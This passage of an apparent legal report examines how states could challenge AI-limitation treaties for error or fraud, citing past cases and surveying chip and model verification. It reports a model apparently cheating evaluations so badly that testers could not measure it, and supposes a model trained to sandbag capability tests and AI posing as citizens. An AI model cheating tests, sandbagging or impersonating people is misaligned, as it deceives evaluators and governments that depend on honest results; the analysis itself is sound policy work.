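| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the test's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The highest estimate corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and the upper end of the middle interval to more than five years. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

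Suppose C joined an agreement in July 2026 because it believed the figure of 11.3 hours, and later learned that 71 was closer to the truth. Its plea would almost certainly fail, because METR had published both numbers together and warned readers not to rely on either. That warning was at least as clear as a temple symbol on the wrong side of a frontier. C's plea would be no stronger if it had thought the model harmless in cyber operations. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the company was treating the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

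C would have a better argument if it had relied on METR's broader conclusion. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement was firmer than any of the uncertain numerical estimates. But it rested partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

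Every test of a frontier model leaves some doubt. If any doubt counted as notice, no state could plead an error about AI capabilities, and the Commission cut part of the court's test so that the rule could still apply in some cases. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the warning covered the mistake the state made. For example, METR warned in its post that GPT-5.6 Sol might be much more capable than its standard score suggested, but did not warn that another developer had a better model.

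### A secret model

Suppose A tests every model B has released, finds them no better than its own, and signs on that basis. Two years later, a defector reveals that a company in B was already running a far stronger model internally on the day of signing. A says it could not have known.

B's best reply is that A knew such models might exist. Developers commonly use models internally before they release them. In its public post, METR discusses OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments and warns that outsiders cannot check some aspects of a model's behaviour without deep access to the company's systems. A government that tests only released models therefore knows that its tests may miss something.

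This reply is probably too broad. If a general suspicion that rivals have secrets were enough, every plea about a hidden model would fail. The warning to Siam was specific and printed on the map. A court should look for a sign of this particular model, such as a leaked test result or more power use than B's known models would need. If A saw such a sign and did not follow it up, it is in much the same position as Siam.

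The court in the temple case also considered the qualifications of the people who saw the map. A has frontier developers, whose staff know how much more capable internal models can be than public ones. C has none, so the same lack of information from B gives C less warning than it gives A.

B may add that A never investigated. A can answer that Siam could have sent its own surveyors into the mountains, while A had no right to enter B's data centres. This is a good answer under Article 48, which does not require a state to have done everything possible to avoid the error. It is weaker under the court's older test, because A could perhaps have made inspection a condition of signing. If A asked for inspections and signed despite B's refusal, the refusal was itself a warning.

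A's plea of error over a secret model is therefore plausible, but only if there was no specific sign of the model and A would have rejected the treaty had it known. A would also have to object promptly after learning of the model. If B hid the model deliberately, A could also plead fraud, but a plea of error would not require A to prove what B intended.

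## Can a state escape because another state deceived it?

If State B deliberately hid its best model when it signed an AI agreement with State A, A can plead fraud as well as error. Article 49 of the Vienna Convention applies when a state was "induced to conclude a treaty by the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State". Like error, fraud makes a treaty voidable, so A may keep the agreement if it prefers.

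Fraud is harder to prove than an innocent mistake because A has to show that B acted dishonestly. But the fraud rule in Article 49 lacks the exceptions in Article 48 for a state that contributed to its own mistake or had notice of it. B therefore cannot defend a lie by arguing that A should have checked. It can still argue that A never believed the lie. If A's satellites had already found a hidden data centre, for example, B's denial did not induce A to sign.

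### What the drafters meant by fraud

In its commentary on the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the International Law Commission wrote that fraudulent conduct includes "any false statements, misrepresentations or other deceitful proceedings" that lead a state to give consent it would otherwise have withheld. The Commission considered a fuller definition, but it had so few precedents that it left the precise scope to later practice and tribunals. It also warned that using the word "fraud" did not bring every detail of national fraud law into treaty law.

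The Commission expected governments to commit fraud only rarely. It also noted that a lie about an essential fact produces an error, so the victim could often rely on the article on error instead. It still kept a separate article on fraud because fraud "destroys the whole basis of mutual confidence between the parties". States may deceive each other more often than the few precedents suggest, because victims cannot complain of fraud they have not discovered.

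Humphrey Waldock, the International Law Commission's rapporteur, reported in 1963 that he had found no recorded case of a state claiming to annul or denounce a treaty for fraud. The textbooks discussed only one possible example, the Webster-Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which settled part of the boundary between the United States and Canada. The American side had withheld a relevant map. Britain did not call this fraud, and Waldock doubted that the United States had any duty to disclose a map that Britain could have obtained for itself.

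Waldock thought that silence could sometimes be fraud. His draft covered a state that concealed an important fact to obtain another's consent, provided that it alone had the information and that good faith required it to disclose all such facts. He compared this with insurance, where the customer must disclose the risks without being asked. His example was a treaty on sharing water resources in which one state fails to mention an underground stream.

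The 1966 text left out Waldock's definition, including the part about silence. B could argue that the Commission considered a rule on silence and dropped it. A could answer that the Commission left the scope of fraud open, and that "deceitful proceedings" is broad enough to include deliberate concealment. A's answer seems better if B had a duty to disclose the fact it concealed. Without such a duty, B was probably only keeping a secret, as states often do in negotiations.

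Bribery is a separate ground under Article 50. The Commission chose the strong word "corruption" so that a state could not escape a treaty because its representative had accepted a small courtesy. A promise of shares in one of B's AI companies might well qualify, but a dinner would not. A would also have to show that the bribe came directly or indirectly from B.

### Timor-Leste and the hidden microphones

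The best-known modern dispute about deception in treaty talks arose from negotiations between Timor-Leste and Australia over oil and gas. When Timor-Leste regained its independence in 2002, the two countries had no settled maritime boundary. The Timorese research group La'o Hamutuk records that their foreign ministers signed the Treaty on Certain Maritime Arrangements in the Timor Sea (CMATS) on 12 January 2006. The treaty divided future revenue from deposits worth tens of billions of dollars and postponed further boundary negotiations for as long as it lasted.

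Timor-Leste later alleged that Australian intelligence officers had secretly listened to its negotiating team during the talks. On 23 April 2013, it started arbitration under an older agreement, the Timor Sea Treaty of 2002, and asked the tribunal to find CMATS invalid. Its main source for the allegation was a former Australian intelligence officer known publicly only as Witness K. Australia's federal prosecution service describes his evidence as central to the case (CDPP, 2023).

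Timor-Leste could get out of the treaty without proving spying. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *In Search of Permanent Maritime Boundaries* (2016) explains that either country could have terminated CMATS from February 2013, because work on the large Greater Sunrise field had not gone ahead in time. But termination would have ended the treaty only for the future, while a finding of invalidity would have meant that it had never been valid.

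On 3 December 2013, two days before the tribunal's first procedural meeting, Australian security officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents and data, including correspondence about the arbitration. Australia's attorney-general said he had issued the warrants on national security grounds and promised that nobody running Australia's case would see the material. Timor-Leste challenged the seizure at the ICJ two weeks later.

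The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014) gave Timor-Leste temporary protection. The judges voted twelve to four to order Australia to keep the seized documents and data sealed and prevent anyone from using them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. They also voted fifteen to one to order Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration or future boundary talks; only the judge Australia had appointed for the case voted against this.

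Meanwhile, Australia asked the arbitrators to exclude Witness K's evidence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2017) records that the arbitrators admitted it provisionally in April 2014 and postponed a final decision until their award. They never reached the award stage. The two governments postponed the September 2014 hearing to negotiate but failed to settle. According to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Timor-Leste* statement, Australia returned the seized documents "without acknowledgment" that it had violated Timor-Leste's rights. The ICJ case ended in June 2015.

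Timor-Leste then revived the arbitration, but suspended it again in October 2016 during a separate conciliation over the boundary. In January 2017 it used the exit clause in CMATS and withdrew its claims. South China Morning Post's *East Timor drops bugging claims against Australia* describes the withdrawal as one of a series of "confidence-building measures" and gives 10 April 2017 as the treaty's last day. The arbitrators closed the case in March 2017 without prejudice to either side's position. They had not ruled on the alleged bugging or on whether it could invalidate a treaty. On 6 March 2018, the two countries signed a treaty fixing their maritime boundaries, as ILA Reporter notes.

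### Is spying on negotiators fraud?

Public accounts of Timor-Leste's claim refer to bad faith more than fraud. CDPP describes the complaint as a failure to negotiate in good faith, and Tatoli (2026), a Timorese news agency, writes of a perceived breach of trust. This wording makes sense because bugging doesn't fit the Commission's explanation of fraud very well. A lie gives the victim a false belief about the deal. If the allegation is true, Australia obtained accurate information about Timor-Leste, which still knew what revenue the treaty offered and what it was giving up.

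A supporter of the fraud argument could reply that secretly planting microphones is a "deceitful proceeding", and that Timor-Leste wrongly believed its discussions were private and might have refused to sign had it known the truth. But Article 49 requires the deceit to have induced consent. The more natural complaint is that Australia learned how little Timor-Leste would accept and therefore offered less. That would be unfair, but Timor-Leste would still have understood the terms it accepted.

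The claim that the spying was in bad faith has more support, though lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. The American Society of International Law's *The Timor Sea Treaty Arbitration* calls spying on a negotiating partner "the antithesis of good faith" and argues that, under general principles of law and the customary law of treaties, it could give Timor-Leste grounds to avoid the treaty. The Conversation's *Australia and Timor Leste in The Hague* accepts that states must negotiate in good faith but points out that the Convention's closed list of grounds does not include a breach of that duty.

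According to The Conversation, bad faith would instead require Australia to make reparation, which might even mean renegotiating the treaty. It also questions whether international law prohibits spying in general, because all states spy and none seems to think this is illegal. It considers one other argument, that Australia violated a peremptory norm by depriving Timor-Leste of control over its natural resources. The difficulty is that a state has only limited sovereign rights, not full sovereignty, over resources in its continental shelf.

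The ICJ's order helps the argument that Australia acted wrongfully. The judges thought it plausible that a state has a right to conduct negotiations or an arbitration without interference from the other side, and suggested that this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states. But the order concerned documents seized in 2013, and at that stage of the case Timor-Leste only had to show that its rights were plausible. The judges did not consider whether spying invalidates a treaty.

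Article 42 makes The Conversation's view more convincing between parties to the Convention. ASIL's argument is more plausible under customary law than under the Convention, but it still needs evidence that states accept bad faith as a ground of invalidity. Spying on negotiators is therefore probably bad faith rather than fraud.

If state B bugs state A's delegation and learns that A will settle for fewer inspections, A may have a claim for reparation but probably cannot annul the AI agreement. A might be able to annul it if B also hacks A's computers and alters the figures in A's briefing papers, because A would then be signing on the basis of false information that B planted.

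### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and it required the original parties to destroy their stocks within nine months of its entry into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union instead expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the weapons programme had continued.

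The law does not treat every part of the Soviet deception over the Biological Weapons Convention as fraud. A Soviet negotiator who told the Americans in 1971 that his country had no biological weapons programme would have been lying about a present fact, and the lie would have been fraud if it had induced the United States to join. But the treaty did not require states to declare existing programmes before joining, so the Soviet government could sign without saying anything about its own. The United States would also have found it hard to show that it relied on such a statement, because President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969.

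The Soviet leadership may instead have said nothing false about its laboratories but signed without intending to give up the weapons. A signature implies that a state means to perform the treaty, so an insincere one misrepresents the state's current intentions. Some national legal systems treat this as fraud. The Commission's reference to "misrepresentations" could include it, but Waldock's draft covered only false statements "of fact", and it is unclear whether he would have counted an intention as a fact.

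If an insincere signature counted as fraud, a state that discovered a serious breach could usually claim that the other side had planned it from the start, and the distinction between fraud and breach would matter much less. A government's diplomats might also sign sincerely while its generals plan to carry on as before. A tribunal should probably accept insincerity as fraud only if it has clear evidence that the people who controlled the state's decision had already decided to cheat.

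Making and storing weapons after March 1975 was a breach, whatever the leadership had intended in 1972. The story about contaminated meat helped conceal the breach, but it came years after the United States had joined, so it could not have induced American consent. A state injured by a breach has other remedies, but its original consent remains valid.

The United States and Britain responded by pressing Moscow for explanations and access. In September 1992 they agreed with Russia on a process that included visits to biological facilities. This was sensible, because both governments wanted the ban to work and annulling the treaty would not have destroyed any Soviet weapons.

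### State B hides a data centre

Suppose that before signing the AI agreement, B gives A a baseline declaration listing nine data centres. It leaves out a tenth centre, which contains 20,000 H100-class chips. At the speed of State C's chips, these could exceed the compute cap in about a day and a half. Even if every entry on B's list is accurate, the declaration is false because B presents it as complete.

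This is the clearest case of fraud. B misrepresented a fact that existed at signing, in a document meant to tell A what B had. A would still have to show that it would have refused to sign had it known the truth. B might answer that A already assumed some cheating and wanted the agreement anyway. That answer would be convincing if A's cabinet papers contained an estimate of B's hidden chips, but less so if they showed that A's ministers had relied on the nine sites to decide whether inspectors could monitor the cap.

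The result can depend on when B files its declaration. If the agreement requires B to file it sixty days after entry into force, A has already consented when B lies. B has then broken its duty to report, but the false declaration did not induce A to sign. A could instead rely on Waldock's rule about silence, because the tenth data centre existed during the negotiations and only B knew about it. But A might struggle to show that good faith required B to reveal its facilities before the date set in the agreement.

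A may also discover the tenth data centre after signing but before ratifying. Waldock's draft would not let a state ratify a treaty knowing of the fraud and then use that fraud to escape, so A would have to either refuse to ratify or accept being bound. Even after ratification, A must object once it knows the facts, because under Article 45 it could lose the claim by continuing to cooperate.

B's government might not have known about the data centre either, if a company had hidden it from the officials who compiled the list. In that case, A would probably have to plead error instead of fraud. Waldock's definition of fraud would have covered statements a state made without caring whether they were true, so a government that signed whatever its companies sent might still have committed fraud. The final text doesn't settle whether such carelessness counts.

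State C might also join after reading B's declaration. B helped negotiate the agreement, so it is a "negotiating State" in relation to C too, and Article 49 does not require B to have directed the lie at C. The hard part for C would be showing that it joined because of the declaration's contents and not because A and B had cut off its chip supply.

### State B understates its model

Suppose instead that B declares every data centre but lies about an unreleased model. During the talks, A asks whether B has a system that can automate AI research. B says no and supplies test results from an older model, although its engineers have just reported that a new one can do most AI research work. This is fraud if A signs because of the answer. It would also be fraud if B gave accurate scores for the older model but called it the most capable system in the country.

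B could deceive A without saying anything about the new model's abilities. For example, B might train the model to perform badly when A's experts test it on dangerous tasks, which AI researchers call sandbagging. This fits the phrase "deceitful proceedings" well, because B arranged the false result that A relied on. If the model underperformed without B's knowledge, A would have to argue error.

If nobody asks about unreleased models and B does not mention them, A has a weaker case. Waldock's example of the underground stream gives A some support, because the agreement depends on monitoring, only B has the information, and A may have no lawful way to get it. But A and B are rivals, and neither expects the other to volunteer the details of its best system. B's silence should count as fraud only if the two states had agreed to exchange such information or if B's other answers made the silence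 misleading.

An official's opinion, such as "We think this model is safe", is not fraudulent merely because the model later proves dangerous. It may be fraudulent if the official had just read a report from B's own laboratory concluding that the model was unsafe.

### State B starts a secret project later

If B declares everything honestly and then starts building a secret data centre six months after signing, it has broken the agreement but did not obtain A's consent by fraud. A can respond under the rules on breach, which may let it suspend or end the agreement.

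An investigator who finds the data centre may struggle to tell whether B built it before A signed and hid it, or built it afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A large facility discovered six months after signing might not have existed when A consented, so its discovery would not by itself prove fraud.

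B might also have approved the secret project the week before it signed. This is another case of an insincere signature, but with better evidence than usual. If B's leaders had chosen a site, assigned the money and ordered their diplomats to sign as cover, A would have a serious argument that the signature itself was a misrepresentation. A's case would be easier if the baseline declaration also covered approved projects, because omitting this one would be a false statement about a present fact.

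Even if A could prove fraud, it may prefer to call B's conduct a breach, because annulling the agreement would free both states from the compute cap. Waldock's draft would have let a deceived state keep the treaty while reserving its claim for any loss. That would suit A if it resented the deception but still feared an unrestricted race more.

### Forged evidence and persuasive machines

B could also use AI to forge evidence that persuades A to negotiate, such as a satellite image or a recording in which A's own scientists appear to warn that a dangerous system is nearly finished. If A signs because of the forgery, Article 49 applies just as it would if B had made the forgery without AI. If a private group made the forgery and B honestly believed it, A's claim would be for error.

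B's negotiators might use an AI system that invents facts by itself. B would be responsible for a false claim in a paper it submitted, but A would still have to show dishonesty. A would have a fairly good case if B's officials knew that the system often made things up and sent its figures without checking them. As with the company's hidden data centre, A would rely on Waldock's view that indifference to the truth is enough.

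B might also use AI to persuade A without deceiving it. Even very effective persuasion is not fraud by itself. If B uses AI to find the true arguments most likely to move A's foreign minister, A has heard good arguments and decided to sign. B does not have to reveal that a machine wrote them, just as it does not have to name its human speechwriters. But B does deceive A if its system poses as an independent scientist, or as thousands of worried citizens in A, because A's government would then misjudge who supports the agreement. A would still have to prove that it signed because of this deception and not because of the arguments.

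## Could coercion, error or fraud be proved?

A state that challenges a treaty on grounds of coercion, error or fraud has to prove what happened before it signed, and the other side usually holds much of the evidence. The most useful precedent for this problem of evidence is a case about naval mines.

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. By Britain's count, the explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers entered the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 more mines. Britain's claim for compensation led to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), which shows how a state can prove something that happened on another state's territory.

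### How Britain proved what Albania knew

Britain never dropped its claim that Albania itself had laid the mines, but it offered almost no evidence for this and concentrated on the charge that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen the ships take mines on board and leave port a few days before the explosions. The judges held that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty. The witness had not seen anyone lay a mine in Albanian waters, and they treated what other people had told him as mere allegation.

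Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The court refused to assume that Albania knew just because the mines were in its waters, and held that a state's control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

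Several facts supported the same conclusion. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area. The experts also sent a blacked-out motor ship along the coast on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery with an Albanian look-out post could see and hear it. After the explosions, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield, and it never held an inquiry.

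The judges found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić disagreed. He thought the conduct of a new and inexperienced government proved little, and pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night.

### How certain must a court be?

The court returned to the standard of proof in 2007, when it decided Bosnia and Herzegovina's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Bosnia argued that it only had to show its allegations were more likely true than not. The court instead required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, including evidence that the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It also repeated the general rule that whoever asserts a fact has to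 prove it.

Neither judgment concerned the validity of a treaty, so applying them to coercion, error and fraud requires inference. A state that pleads coercion under Article 52 accuses another of unlawfully using or threatening force, so a court would probably want very strong proof. The International Court of Justice was dismissive of Iceland's unproved charge against the Royal Navy. Fraud is also a serious accusation but less grave than genocide, so a court might accept somewhat less certainty.

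A state that pleads error does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so the standard of proof should be lower than for coercion or fraud. The rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it should also help that state. If State A pleads error and State B says that A contributed to the error or had notice of it, B should have to prove that.

The three claims need different evidence:

- For coercion, State C has to prove that someone used or threatened force unlawfully and that this brought about its consent. C received the threat, so it should have its own record of it. The effect on C's decision will appear mainly in its cabinet papers and in the memories of its ministers.
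- For error, A has to prove what it believed when it signed and why, that the belief was false, and that it was an essential basis of A's consent. A's own files can show the belief, but the true facts may be inside B.
- For fraud, A has to prove the true facts at signing, B's deceptive conduct, and B's knowledge of the truth. It also has to show that the deception led it to sign. B controls most of this evidence, except for what A's own papers reveal about A's reasons.

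A state's own evidence about why it signed is easy to distrust. In the genocide case, the court repeated its preference for records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It gives particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representatives admit something unfavourable to it, and is cautious about material prepared for the case. If C's cabinet secretary wrote down the ministers' reaction on the night of the threat, that note would carry much more weight than a former minister's statement two years later, when C's new government wants its data centres back. An internal message in which A's officials say they frightened C would be stronger evidence still.

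### What verification can show about the day of signing

Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether states are keeping an AI agreement, mainly to detect breaches while it is in force. But a claim of invalidity concerns what existed, and what officials knew and believed, when the states signed. Power meters, for example, cannot show why a foreign minister signed, and a meter installed in March cannot measure a training run that ended in January.

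Verifying compliance and proving fraud overlap when a state joins the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding hidden chips, controlling new ones, and preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor. If the controls on new chips work, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins. That search covers much the same facts as a claim that the state's baseline declaration was fraudulent.

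| Method | What it can show about the past | Maturity | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | How many chips a state's companies had bought by the date of signing | Partly possible now from sales and production records | Where every older chip is, or who knew about it |
| Inspections | Which chips and equipment are still on a site, and what its records contain | Possible now if the state allows access | What left before the inspectors arrived |
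| Power and network measurements | Past electricity use, if someone kept records | Ordinary electricity records exist; specialised monitoring needs more development | What chips were doing before anyone installed the monitors |
| On-chip mechanisms | Past computing jobs, if the chips were already keeping secure logs | Limited versions exist, but states could not yet rely on them | Anything that happened before logging began |
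| National intelligence | Construction dates, orders and private messages from before signing | In use now | Whether a source is reliable, unless others can examine it |
| Interviews | What staff saw, did and heard | Possible now | Anything the staff do not know, have forgotten or will not disclose |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and officials' knowledge of them, perhaps with documents | Possible now if states protect the people who report | Whether a project is clean merely because nobody has come forward |

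Chip tracking can reach furthest back because manufacturers already keep sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips was much harder. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15 per cent of the total, although Epoch did not try to list smaller sites.

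Satellite images can help to date a building, but they work best for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection is much less reliable for smaller facilities, and acknowledge that they base their estimate of the size at which this begins on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a picture of a data centre taken the week before signing does not show how many chips were inside.

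Inspectors could start work with little new technology. They could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of the other methods it surveys need years of research first. A count soon after signing would be useful evidence in a later dispute because B would have had less time to buy new chips or lose old ones.

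*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes the more technical methods. Network monitors would examine data passing between chips and compare it with the work a developer has declared. Power meters and other sensors would help estimate how much computing a site had done, so inspectors could check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, but nobody has yet solved all the technical problems or tested the methods thoroughly against a determined state.

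Inspectors could also re-run part of a training job to see whether it produces the results the developer declared. If B kept the code, data and intermediate versions of a model it trained before signing, experts could test its account of how it made the model in this way. They would learn much less about a training run that B had never mentioned.

The best records might eventually come from AI chips themselves, which could digitally sign certificates showing which code and data had produced a model. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are probably not robust enough, and replacing the insecure ones could involve millions of chips. Even perfect records would help in a dispute over consent only if the chips had started keeping them before the state signed the agreement.

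Baker and colleagues consider interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work the most readily available methods, but are unsure how effective they would be. They are the most important methods for proving fraud, because only people and their documents can show what B's officials knew. An engineer might say that a minister was briefed about the hidden model, but she might have a grudge or have only heard about the briefing from a colleague, much like Britain's Yugoslav witness.

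### North Korea's first declaration

A baseline declaration helps an accuser because it commits a state to a definite account that inspectors can test. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea gave the agency its baseline declaration, an initial report on its nuclear material.

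North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. An IAEA briefing to the UN Security Council described the declared amount as small. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. If both came from the operation North Korea described, the samples should have matched each other and the fuel's recorded history in the reactor.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) found that samples taken in 1992 did not match North Korea's statement about 1990. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had extracted grams or even kilograms more plutonium than it declared.

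The United States also gave the agency satellite images of two structures missing from the initial report. A United Nations account describes both as the type normally used to store nuclear waste. Samples from them might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. Agency officials briefly saw part of one building in September 1992, but North Korea then refused further access. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency using another state's intelligence. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the report.

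North Korea offered an innocent explanation in a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated, saying that a solution from a basic plutonium extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank. It also accused the agency's director general of treating unconfirmed inconsistencies as established fact. The experiment might explain why the waste looked wrong, but it would less obviously explain why the plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel.

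In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The board did not find that any had. Its finding depended on North Korea's refusal to cooperate, which was much easier to prove than a secret stock of plutonium.

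The evidence that North Korea obtained the agreement by fraud would have been weaker. The samples suggested that the declaration was false or incomplete, but did not show who in the government knew. North Korea also filed the declaration 24 days after the inspection agreement took effect, so even a deliberate lie in it could not have induced the agency to sign.

### State B's missing chips

Suppose B gives A a baseline declaration of 300,000 chips, of the same class as C's, before they sign an AI agreement. A year later, A's analysts add up manufacturers' sales and customs records and conclude that B should have had 340,000 on the date of the declaration. The extra 40,000 could together reach the compute cap in about 17 hours, so A has good reason to investigate, but the gap does not yet prove that B lied.

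| Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Some chips failed and their owners scrapped or returned them | Repair and disposal records that include serial numbers |
| B counted installed chips but left out those in warehouses or in transit | The declaration's counting rules, delivery records and a physical count |
| The owners sold chips abroad or moved them to foreign data centres | Export records and confirmation from the receiving country |
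| A and B used different units, such as individual chips and boards carrying several | A new count with the same unit for both |
| A's analysts counted a shipment twice or estimated sales badly | Original invoices and serial numbers |
| A company hid chips from B's government | The company's purchase records, its reports to the government and interviews with its staff |

The case also depends on the accuracy of A's estimate. If the margin of error is 10 per cent, B had between 306,000 and 374,000 chips, and the declaration still looks too low. If it is 15 per cent, the range starts at 289,000 and the declaration may be correct. Epoch's work suggests caution about public records, because it left more than a fifth of the world's frontier AI chips unattributed to any named company. The gap between B's declaration and A's estimate is smaller, at about 12 per cent of the estimate. Manufacturers'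 serial numbers would give A stronger evidence.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to an unclear finding in steps. A state could first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation and request more intrusive checks at particular sites. If these steps failed, it could demand a temporary pause in computing or impose limited penalties. A should also state in writing that it reserves the right to challenge the treaty, so that B cannot later treat A's patience as acceptance under Article 45.

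Suppose B's records show that its companies had scrapped 10,000 of the missing chips and sold 12,000 abroad. Inspectors find another 8,000 in warehouses, still in their boxes. B probably should have declared those, but an official may honestly have thought that the form covered only working chips. Inspectors eventually find the remaining 10,000 running in an undeclared data centre, and delivery records and old satellite images together show that they were there before A signed.

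A can now prove that the declaration was false. To plead error, it also needs documents from the time showing that it relied on B's figure and would have refused to sign if it had known about the data centre. B will reply that nobody rejects a treaty over 3 per cent of the declared chips. A could answer this better if its ministers had asked whether the list included every large facility than if they had cared only about the approximate total.

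For fraud, A must also show that B's government knew about the data centre. Its location in B does not prove this, just as the location of the mines did not prove that Albania knew about them. But few innocent explanations would remain if soldiers guarded the building, a ministry paid its electricity bill, and an early draft of the declaration listed the site but a later draft left it out.

B's reaction to the discovery could also be evidence, since Albania's failure to investigate the mines helped Britain's case. If B did not know that a company was hiding chips, A would expect B to question the company. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require host governments to report violations, and that a failure to report might then indicate complicity. Such a failure would be weaker evidence of fraud, because B's government might have learned of the data centre after signing and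 covered it up out of embarrassment.

### What a state gives away to prove its case

The documents that would prove a government's claim are often ones it badly wants to keep secret. C's cabinet papers might show that its ministers signed because of A's warship, but also how poorly C could defend its ports. To prove that it relied on B's declaration, A might have to disclose how much cheating it had expected and was prepared to tolerate. If A claims that it misjudged B's best model, it may need to explain how it tests models and what its own models can do.

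Intelligence is even harder to disclose. A photograph can reveal how much detail a satellite can capture, and a copied message can show B which communications A has been reading. If the draft declaration came from an official in B's ministry, B may be able to work out who supplied it.

States have kept secrets from the court with little consequence. In the Corfu case, the judges asked Britain for the naval orders given to its ships. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the refusal did not change the conclusions the judges drew from the events. In the genocide case, Serbia blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records. The court did not order Serbia to produce the full versions, though it noted Bosnia's suggestion that the judges could draw their own conclusions.

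This favours the state defending the treaty. B can withhold its files and argue that A has not proved fraud, while A loses if it withholds the only document that proves its case. The more liberal approach to inference in *Corfu Channel* helps A, but A still needs enough facts to rule out other reasonable explanations.

A could try to take the evidence by force or by hacking. Britain defended its minesweeping partly by arguing that it had to secure the mines before someone removed them. The court unanimously held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. It warned that only the most powerful states could use such a right to collect evidence, and that the right might corrupt international justice. Yet the judges relied on what the minesweepers had found. A court might also consider files that A had stolen from B's data centre, but A could still be responsible for the break-in.

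Technology may reduce how much each side has to reveal. Baker and colleagues discuss confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. B could use it to let A test a model without handing over a copy. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a confidential evaluation of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, although current versions of the technology may not withstand attacks by a state. In a dispute about fraud, B would also have to show that the model being tested was the one that existed at signing, not an older or weaker one. Scher and Thiergart say that confirming evaluators have the right model is one of the main difficulties even in routine testing.

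The court could also appoint independent experts. In the Corfu case, it appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and both governments could comment on their findings. A similar panel might examine A's intelligence or B's model in private and report only its conclusions. B would reasonably complain if it could not see the evidence that convinced the panel, and A might not trust any foreign expert with the name of its source. Scher and colleagues accept that even routine verification under the MIRI draft could leak sensitive information.

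A might therefore prefer not to prove the fraud, so that its informant can stay in place and warn it about B's next project. But if A knows of the fraud and keeps cooperating with B, under Article 45 it could lose the right to challenge the treaty.

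## Who would decide, and what would follow if the challenge succeeded?

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants a treaty declared invalid must send the other parties written notice of what it proposes to do about the treaty and why. It must then wait at least three months before acting, or less in a case of "special urgency".

Suppose State C joined the AI agreement because State A's ambassador threatened to destroy C's data centres with missiles. State B did not know about the threat. Two years later, C's new government sends its notice. If no party objects within three months, C can complete the challenge with a formal declaration, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A single objection prevents this, and A will certainly object.

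C can also wait until A accuses it of breaking the compute cap, then send its notice in reply and plead coercion, even if it has never formally raised the threat before.

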